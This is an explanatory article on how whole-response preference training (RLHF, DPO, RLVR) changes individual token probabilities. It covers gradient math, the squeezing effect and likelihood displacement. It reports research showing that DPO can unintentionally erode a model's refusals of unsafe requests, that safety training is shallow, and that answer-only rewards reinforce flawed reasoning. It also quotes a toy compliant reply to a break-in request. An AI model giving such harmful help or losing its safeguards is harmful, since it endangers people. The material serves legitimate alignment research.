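# Which tokens preference training on whole responses changes

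## What does a preference over whole responses tell a model?

Preference training is a stage in making AI assistants in which a language model learns from judgments about its answers. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, and usually a round of imitating example conversations. A person, another model or an automatic check judges whether one complete response is better than another, or whether a response is correct, without marking which words made it so. But a language model writes one small piece of text, or token, at a time, and its parameters determine only the probabilities of those tokens, so training can only change those probabilities. Researchers have therefore asked which parts of a response change. The changes might be limited to a few words that settle the judgment, such as the opening of a refusal or the last number in a calculation, or they might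 extend to the surrounding reasoning and prose.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions* describes as words, parts of words or single characters. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The system draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

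The probability of a whole response is a product. Course notes from Calvin University work through "tell me a joke": the probability of "tell", times that of "me" after "tell", and so on to the last word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The policy $\pi$ is the model being trained. A token with probability 0.5 adds −0.693 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds −4.605. Raschka's *next token prediction* uses these two values, with the sign reversed, to illustrate training loss. A token with probability 0.9 adds only −0.105, so one token at 0.01 changes the sum about as much as 44 tokens at 0.9.

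### RLHF, DPO and RLVR

The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained the model to imitate demonstrations that hired labelers had written. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt; nine responses give 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to map a prompt and a response to a single number. The difference between two such numbers represents the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response. Labelers also recorded whether a response gave harmful advice or made things up,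 but these marks applied to the whole response. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

In the last stage the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. One prompt gets one response and one reward, and the episode ends. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

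where $r$ is the reward, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. Ouyang and colleagues charged it token by token. It is the only part of their reward that differs between tokens, and it measures departure from the reference model, with no regard to quality. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also maintains a running estimate of the reward still to come, which can vary the size of the update along the response. That estimate, however, has no token-by-token judgments of quality to learn from.

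Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective by training directly on pairs of responses, with no sampling during training. Each item in the dataset holds a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

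The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ again controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which grows when the policy raises the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected response's.

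Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that after some training the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 while that of the rejected one has fallen by 3. The margin is then 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. The loss is the same whether the rise of 2 comes from a single token that became about seven times as probable or from twenty tokens that each became about 10% more probable.

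According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builders of open models took up DPO from late 2023, and the main area of innovation has since moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of open models, introduced the name. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For school mathematics problems, the function extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer. For instructions such as a length limit, a small program tests whether the text complies. In the Tulu 3 runs, a correct response earned 10 and an incorrect one earned 0, so muddled working that reached the right number earned as much as a clean solution. The Tulu 3 objective includes the KL penalty, but the blogger nrehiew notes in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional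 Lens* that people are often more comfortable removing it in RLVR, because an automatic check is less biased than a learned reward.

RLVR belongs here because, like preference training, it scores a whole response but adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. It involves no preference in the everyday sense, since nobody compares two answers.

### Reasoning traces and final answers

That gap is widest in reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace and then a final answer addressed to the user. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero with a template that put one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. For mathematics, the model received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for following the required format. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) describes this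 arrangement as typical of RLVR, where the output may contain both reasoning and an answer, and the reward usually depends on the answer.

The update still covers everything the model wrote. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses to each question and gave each one an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward counts only correctness and four of the 16 responses are right, each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. That advantage applies to every token in the response, including the hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens.

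DeepSeek-AI changed which parts of the response it scored for R1, the successor that it also trained on general requests. The helpfulness reward model assessed only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the harmlessness reward model assessed both the reasoning and the summary. A further reward measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. The description "trained on the answer only" may therefore fit only some of the rewards in a pipeline.

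### One bit and forty words

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. One response reads: "I can't help with breaking into someone's home. If you are locked out of your own, a locksmith can let you in." The other reads: "Sure. Start with the back door, which people often leave unlocked, and then try the ground-floor windows." A labeler prefers the refusal.

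That verdict is a single bit of information about 39 words, or somewhat more tokens, since punctuation marks and parts of split words count separately. None of the tokens has its own label. A human reader would say that "can't" and "Sure" mattered most, but the data doesn't record that. The labeler may have liked the suggestion of a locksmith or ignored it. "Unlocked" is harmless in most conversations but is part of the problem in this one.

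In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) observe that a preference often depends on particular words or phrases, such as a toxic term, while DPO works on complete responses. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge sentences and units of meaning, such as whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. They say a single token often has no interpretable merit outside its sentence, so inferring token-level rewards from one score for the whole response is an ill-posed problem. The two groups disagree about whether there is a right answer at the token level, but agree that the score does not supply it.

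Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with longer texts. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares it to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns who won each game but not which moves mattered. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar criticism in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. When a response reaches the right answer, he said, training reinforces every token along the way, including the wrong turns, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw". This is a fair description of a single update, but over many updates the noise can partly cancel out. Training pushes a phrase that is equally common in good and bad responses in both directions, while it keeps pushing a phrase associated with success in the same direction. How much of the noise averages out is an empirical question.

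### Three meanings of "changed"

To say that training "changed" a token can mean three different things, and published claims are easy to misread when they run together.

The first is the gradient, which is computed before the parameters change. For each parameter, it gives whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how fast. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is also a sum, with one term per token. DPO multiplies all the terms from a pair of responses by a common factor.

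Next comes the shift in the model's probabilities at a position, which a researcher can measure by running the trained model and the reference model on the same text. The log-ratio is the log-probability of the token actually written under the trained model, minus its log-probability under the reference model. KL divergence takes in the whole vocabulary at that position:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

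where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The two measures can disagree. If the written token stays at 0.50 while two alternatives swap probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, the log-ratio is zero and the KL divergence is about 0.42.

A push at a token may not change the model's probabilities there. Because all positions share the same parameters, pushes from different examples add up and may cancel, and a push at one token can change the probabilities at another, even for prompts that were not in the training data.

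The third meaning is the effect on behaviour, such as whether the model now refuses where it used to comply, or gets a sum right that it used to get wrong. A deciding token is one whose choice substantially changes the expected judgment of the whole response. Shallow safety alignment is the idea that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of a response. It is primarily a claim about shifted probabilities, and connecting it with behaviour takes separate experiments.

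The refusal above shows that training can change a token's probability without changing anything a labeler would notice in the response. Near the end of the refusal, "a locksmith can let you in" could as well have been "a locksmith can get you in", with the same words following in either case. Suppose the reference model gives "let" and "get" a probability of 0.50 each, and training raises "let" to 0.55. The log-ratio for "let" is then 0.095, and the KL divergence is 0.005.

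The same numbers can apply at the first token, with "I" and "Sure" starting at 0.50 each and "I" rising to 0.55. The log-ratio and the KL divergence are the same as before. So is the starting gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit, which depends only on the token's probability. But if every response that opens with "I" refuses and every one that opens with "Sure" complies, the model's refusal rate rises from 50% to 55%. If the system always picked the most probable token, raising "I" from 0.48 to 0.53 would turn every compliance into a refusal.

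Twenty tokens like "let" would add 1.9 to the response's total log-ratio, and the opening would add 0.1. Ranking tokens by their share of that total would put the opening far down the list, although it accounts for the entire change in behaviour in this example.

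## How does DPO divide one preference among many tokens?

DPO multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability in a pair by the same number, with a plus sign in the chosen response and a minus sign in the rejected one. If the resulting change is concentrated on a few tokens, that must be because the tokens' own gradients differ or because some of them cancel out.

### One weight for the whole pair

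Let $m$ be the margin of one pair, so that the pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(-m)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient. What remains of $\nabla_\theta m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which means in the direction

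$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ multiplies both sums. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and falls to 0.038 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.0007 at a margin of 5. It is largest for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they trained without this factor.

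The factor therefore determines how much each pair counts relative to other pairs. It is the same for every token within a pair, so in the refusal about the neighbour's house, "can't" gets the same weight as "locksmith". Even a token whose probability has already risen a great deal gets the same factor as the others, because the factor depends only on the total margin.

### How large a token's gradient is

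The tokens' own gradients do differ, and the softmax function explains much of the difference. Take one position, where the model gives each possible token $v$ a logit $z_v$ and a probability $\pi(v)$, and let $y$ be the token that the response contains. Differentiating the log of the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = y] - \pi(v)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the written token and 0 for all others. As a vector this is $e_y - \pi$, with $e_y$ holding a 1 in the place of $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Raising the probability of $y$ means raising its own logit and lowering every other logit in proportion to its probability.

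In the logit gradient, the entry for the written token is $1 - \pi(y)$. The other entries are negative, and their sizes add up to $1 - \pi(y)$ because the probabilities sum to one. The sum of the absolute values, the ℓ1 norm, is therefore $2(1 - \pi(y))$. It is 0.02 for a token at probability 0.99, 1 for a token at 0.5 and 1.98 for a token at 0.01, so one token at 0.01 has as large a logit gradient as 99 tokens at 0.99 combined.

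The size of the push on each token depends on how surprising the token was to the model, not on what a labeler thought of it. An unusual synonym gets a large push, while a word that decides the labeler's judgment gets almost none if the model was already nearly certain to write it.

### Two solutions that differ in one number

Suppose the question is how many pens are in three packs of four. The chosen response is "Three packs of four pens make 12." and the rejected response is "Three packs of four pens make 14." Assume each number is a single token.

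Both responses contain the same tokens after the same preceding text up to the word "make". Each of these tokens contributes the same gradient to both sums, so the subtraction cancels it exactly. This holds for every parameter in the network, whatever probabilities the model gives these tokens.

At the number the responses part, but the preceding text is still the same, so the model has only one distribution $\pi$ there. The difference between the two logit gradients is

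$$(e_{12} - \pi) - (e_{14} - \pi) = e_{12} - e_{14}$$

The probabilities cancel, so the push raises the logit of "12", lowers the logit of "14" and has an ℓ1 norm of 2, whether the model initially favoured the right answer or the wrong one.

The full stop follows "12" in one response and "14" in the other, so its two contributions may not cancel exactly. But if the model gives it a probability of 0.99 in both cases, each response contributes only 0.02, with opposite signs. Even if those two contributions don't cancel at all, the number accounts for 98% of the total logit push. The number gets this share, although nobody labelled it as the mistake, because everything before it is identical in both responses and what follows is easy to predict.

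### When the reasoning differs too

Suppose the chosen response stays the same, but the rejected one is now "Adding the packs gives 4 + 4 + 4 = 14." The responses diverge at the first word, so the push there is $e_{\text{Three}} - e_{\text{Adding}}$, with an ℓ1 norm of 2. The push at the number in the previous example was just as large, although here neither word is a better way to begin.

From the second word on, the two responses have different contexts, so no gradient terms cancel exactly. DPO pushes each chosen token up and each rejected token down, with a logit gradient of size $2(1 - \pi)$. If the model gives "12" a probability of 0.95 after the chosen working, the correct answer contributes only 0.1, a twentieth of the push on the choice of opening word. If the model gives "14" a probability of 0.02 after "4 + 4 + 4 =", the wrong answer contributes 1.96. The update also pushes down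 "packs", "gives" and the three 4s, even though they are all correct.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) object to this feature of DPO in *GAW-PO* and show it in real preference data. In one example, the task was to extract drug combinations from a sentence. The rejected response copied several drug names correctly but also listed a gene and a laboratory technique as a combination. Standard DPO penalises the correct names along with the false combination, so they and others have proposed variants that weight each token separately.

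Building the pairs differently can also spare correct tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues describe a method called Step-DPO, which finds the first wrong step in a solution and contrasts a correct and an incorrect continuation from that point. Both responses share the correct steps before it, so those steps cancel in the loss and DPO doesn't directly push their probabilities up or down. When the pair is two independently written solutions, the same loss function directly pushes the probabilities of nearly all the early reasoning.

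Over a whole dataset, some of the unwanted pushes cancel out, as noise does in reinforcement learning. But if most of the chosen solutions come from a model that writes differently, the pushes toward its style add up, and training changes the style along with the answers.

### Low-probability tokens in reinforcement learning

The factor $1 - \pi$ also appears in reinforcement learning, where researchers have measured its effects more closely. The advantage $A$ replaces DPO's pair weight, so a token's logit gradient has an ℓ1 norm of $2|A|(1 - \pi)$ in the first update on a fresh batch. Something like prefix cancellation also happens if the algorithm weights all tokens equally. The advantages in a group of responses to one question sum to zero, so the gradients on any opening that all the responses share cancel out.

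Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the factor $1 - \pi$ in the logit gradient also bounds gradients inside the network. At any layer, the size of one token's gradient lies between two multiples of $1 - \pi$, as long as no layer shrinks or stretches its input beyond fixed limits. Those limits multiply from layer to layer, so the two bounds may be far apart. But the gradient norms the researchers measured over all the model's parameters were roughly proportional to $1 - \pi$.

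Their experiment trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles. They sorted the tokens of a batch into four bands by probability and applied the update from one band at a time. The update from tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed probabilities in nearly the same pattern as the full update. It also changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than the update from those tokens did.

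Here, a push at one position changes the probabilities at another. Among tokens with probabilities above 0.75 in responses with a positive advantage, slightly fewer than half became more probable after a full update, although each token's own gradient pushed its probability up. Yang and colleagues treated this as interference. They tried giving low-probability tokens less weight and, separately, updating them before the rest. Together, the two changes improved a smaller model's results on the puzzles by 46.2%.

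*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a larger figure. The gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 had 409% of the full gradient's norm, while the gradient from tokens above 0.8 had 50%. One group's gradient can be larger than the full gradient because gradients are vectors, and opposing vectors partly cancel when added. Someone who walks four steps east and three steps west ends up one step east of the start, so the eastward steps are 400% of the net distance. Averaging can also push the figure above 100%. If the low-probability tokens made up a tenth of a batch, dividing their summed gradient by the number of low-probability tokens instead of the number of tokens in the batch would make it ten times as large.

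We can't tell from the 409% alone which of these explanations is correct, but under either one it is not a share of what the model learns. If the gradients are plain sums, the combined gradient of all tokens above 0.2 must have a norm of at least 309% and point largely in the opposite direction. Since the tokens above 0.8 reach only 50%, those between 0.2 and 0.8 must contribute at least 259%.

High-probability tokens can also come to dominate. Algorithms of this kind often make several updates on one batch of responses, and they discard a token's push once its probability has moved too far in the direction of that push. Rare tokens reach this limit soonest because their probabilities change most, in relative terms, from update to update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* found that low-probability tokens had much larger gradients than high-probability tokens when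 the model had changed little since it wrote the responses. After many updates on the same batch, high-probability tokens had larger gradients. Yang and colleagues made only two updates per batch.

The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether training can do without low-probability tokens. During training, their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could sample each token only from the most probable ones, up to a combined probability of 0.95. Even this mild filter lowered performance substantially, and stricter filters lowered it further. The result shows that low-probability tokens have to appear in training, since a model that never writes an unlikely token never tries an unlikely step. But because the filter acts on the sampling and not on the gradient, the result leaves open whether the large gradients of these tokens are responsible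 for the learning.

The Qwen Pilot Team also obtained gains by giving low-probability tokens more weight, whereas Yang and colleagues gave them less. Gradient size alone is evidently a poor guide to which tokens deserve emphasis. The term $1 - \pi$ also does not depend on the judgment, although over many samples the RLHF gradient does, since it amounts to a covariance between token choices and reward.

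### The squeezing effect

In DPO, the factor $1 - \pi$ weakens the push on a chosen token as that token becomes more probable, but strengthens the push on a rejected token towards its maximum as that token becomes less probable. Only the shared factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ limits the push on the rejected token.

Where a rejected response continues in a context of its own, pushing down its next token changes the logits in the direction $\pi - e_y$. The logit of the rejected token falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose the model gives four possible tokens the probabilities below and the rejected response contains D. A step of size one, far larger than a real one, has this effect:

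| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.890 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

D started with a probability of only 0.01, yet A gains 0.09, mostly from B and C, which nobody rejected. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) named this the squeezing effect and proved that pushing down one output of a softmax lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable other output. The remaining outputs tend to fall, and they fall further when the rejected output was already unlikely. Rejected outputs are often unlikely in DPO, because many datasets contain responses that people or other models wrote.

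To see whether this happens in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of the training responses and of paraphrases not seen in training. All of these fell during DPO, including those of the chosen responses. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most probable token at every position in each chosen response. The average total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs.

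The gain went to what the model was already likely to produce, which need not be what the labeler preferred. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be why some models repeat phrases after preference training. As a remedy, they trained the model before DPO to imitate the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected tokens were no longer unlikely. The resulting model was slightly worse than the baseline before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT as a judge preferred its responses to the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude 60%.

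At the first token where the chosen and rejected responses differ, the two copies of $\pi$ in the logit gradient cancel, so the squeezing effect does not arise in that gradient. The chosen response can still lose probability at that token.

### When the chosen response becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall without the chosen response becoming more probable. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 7, the margin and the loss are the same as in the earlier example, where the chosen response rose by 2 and the rejected one fell by 3. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when training lowers the loss while the average log-probability of the chosen responses also falls.

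Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, traced the fall to what they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. One small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, and to a first approximation it changes the log-probabilities by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

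where $C$ is the step size times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the two responses pull the parameters in similar directions. Suppose that $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the inner product is 5. The chosen response then changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of $C$. The margin has grown, and both responses have become less probable. With the two squared norms exchanged, both would become more probable. The chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if the inner product is smaller than both squared norms.

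Responses that share many tokens tend to have similar gradients. Yuan and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues linked the fall in the chosen response's probability to pairs that differ in few tokens. Yuan and colleagues then analyzed a simplified model with two responses that differ in one token. The probabilities of the chosen response's tokens stay the same before that token, rise at it, and fall at every position after it, even though the later tokens are the same in both responses.

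A word that appears in both responses can lose probability because the model gives it different probabilities after the two numbers. Suppose the pens example continues with a shared explanation, and the model gives one of its words a probability of 0.8 after "12" and 0.6 after "14". The chosen response pushes the word's logit up by 0.2, and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.4. If the two contexts are so similar that a push in one applies fully in the other, the net push is 0.2 downward. If the word has only one alternative, a unit step lowers its log-probability after "12" by 0.08. The same step raises the log-probability of "12" by $1 - \pi(12) + \pi(14)$, which is 0.6 if "12" starts at 0.6 and "14" at 0.2. Eight such words after the number lose 0.64 in total, so the whole chosen response becomes less probable.

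Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more probable. When the researchers added the word "sentiment" to both, the chosen response became less probable, and its probability fell further when they added "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposite directions, while those for the shared words were closely aligned. So the chosen sentiment word still became more probable, but the shared words lowered the probability of the whole response.

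Shared words cannot fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues also found it when the chosen and rejected responses had no words in common. They used DPO to train three models on a single prompt with single-token responses. When "No" was the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When "Yes" was chosen and "No" rejected, the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants of the same word, such as lowercase "yes", took its place.

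This happens because training changes logits through the model's parameters. The model computes a token's logit as the inner product of that token's vector and a hidden vector that represents the text so far. When training pushes "No" up and "Never" down, it moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This raises the logit of every token whose vector has a positive inner product with that difference.

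Suppose one coordinate runs from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2, and that "No" and "Never" agree on all the others. Subtracting "Never" from "No" then gives +1 on this coordinate and 0 on the rest. Adding this difference to the hidden vector changes the logit of "Never" by −2, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Yes" by +2. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Similarly, a push of $e_{12} - e_{14}$ touches only the logits of "12" and "14", but the resulting parameter change can move all the logits.

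For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of those vectors over the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues grouped pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by score into sets of 512 and trained models on these sets. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores. Grouping the pairs by edit distance, the measure of word overlap that Pal and colleagues had proposed, did not predict the drops. The GPT-2 result still holds for responses constructed to differ in one word, but in ordinary preference data, word overlap seems to be a poor measure of gradient overlap.

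Displacement can undo the behaviour that training is meant to produce. Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two of its responses to each request in a set of unsafe ones. If only one response was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to choose. After DPO on these pairs, the model's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

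In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. If both begin "I can't help with that", the opening cancels, and the pair gives no direct push towards refusing. Training then acts on the differences between the two refusals, but changes to the shared parameters can still make both less likely. Training only on pairs of two compliant responses had the same effect. When only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores were kept, DPO raised the refusal rate.

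## Why would training push hardest on the tokens that decide the judgment?

A token's gradient is large when the model gave that token a low probability, whether or not the token affects the judgment. Yet safety training seems to act mostly on the tokens that decide the judgment. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a response, where the model begins to refuse or comply. Two theoretical papers give different reasons. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that training doesn't push on later tokens because they no longer affect the judgment. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that training pushes little on later tokens because the model already gives them a high probability.

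### Expected harm at each token

Young assumes a function that gives every complete response a harm score between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This is the RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward and $\lambda$ equal to $1/\beta$.

An unfinished response has no harm score, but it does have an expected one. Young defines the expected harm after $t$ tokens, and the change that token $t$ makes to it, as

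$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t], \qquad \Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

The expectation averages over everything the model might write next. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the model's average harm on the prompt. After the last token, $h_T$ is the score of the finished response.

At any position, $h_{t-1}$ is already the average of the values that $h_t$ can take, so $\Delta_t$ averages zero whatever the model has written so far. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, and a gambler's winnings in a fair game are the usual example. The changes at different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

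$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Harm}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t, \qquad I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$$

Young calls $I_t$ the harm information at position $t$. It measures how much of the variation in harm between responses to the same prompt comes from the choice of token at that position.

These quantities have older names in reinforcement learning. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only reward comes at the end. Here $h_t$ is the value of a state and $\Delta_t$ is the advantage of a token, with the signs reversed because harm counts as negative reward. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates a state's value by sampling several continuations of the unfinished response and averaging their scores. Ten continuations at each position of a 500-token response would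 require 5,000 extra samples, so *VinePPO* estimates one advantage per reasoning step instead of one per token.

### Two small examples

In the earlier refusal example, the first token is equally likely to be "I" or "Sure", and it decides whether the response refuses (a harm score of 0) or complies (a score of 1). Suppose the second token also has two equally likely options, but neither affects the harm. Expected harm starts at 0.5 and moves to 0 or 1 at the first token, a change of 0.5 either way, so the harm information there is 0.25. Expected harm doesn't change at the second token, so the harm information there is 0.

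Suppose a reasoning model writes one reasoning step and then an answer, which is either harmful or harmless. Half the time, the model mentions in the step that the user may not own the house, and the chance of a harmful answer falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Otherwise, the model takes the request at face value, and the chance rises to 0.8. Expected harm changes by 0.3 in either case, so the step has harm information of 0.3², or 0.09.

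The answer then moves expected harm to 0 or 1. From 0.2, expected harm rises by 0.8 a fifth of the time and otherwise falls by 0.2, so the average squared change is 0.16, and it is the same starting from 0.8. The total is again 0.25, with 0.09 from the reasoning and 0.16 from the answer. The reasoning therefore has 36% of the harm information, although the harm score depends only on the answer.

### The gradient as a covariance

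Young's central theorem gives the gradient of expected harm exactly:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\!\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The covariance is over the tokens the model could write at position $t$. It is zero if they all lead to the same expected harm, however large the individual token gradients are. Otherwise it is generally nonzero, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

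The proof starts from a standard identity in reinforcement learning: the gradient of an average score is the average of the score times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Harm is a constant plus the sum of the changes $\Delta_s$, and the log-probability gradient is a sum over tokens. Multiplying the two sums gives a term for every pair of a change at position $s$ and a token gradient at position $t$. Most of these terms average zero:

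- If $s$ comes before $t$, the model has already made the change when it chooses token $t$. The token gradient averages zero over the possible tokens, because their probabilities always sum to one.
- If $s$ comes after $t$, the change itself averages zero, given everything up to token $t$.

Only the terms with $s = t$ remain, and they are the covariances. The constant also drops out, because the token gradients average to zero.

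For the logits, the covariance entry for token $v$ is $\pi(v)\,(h(v) - h_{t-1})$, where $h(v)$ is the expected harm after writing $v$. In the first example, the entry for "Sure" is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the entry for "I" is −0.25. Training therefore lowers the logit of "Sure" and raises that of "I". Both entries at the second token are zero.

If the step and the answer in the reasoning example are one token each, the entry for the riskier step is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The entry for a harmful answer is 0.16 after either step (0.2 × 0.8 after the safer one and 0.8 × 0.2 after the riskier one). The push on the reasoning is therefore almost as large as the push on the answer, although the reasoning has only a little more than half as much harm information.

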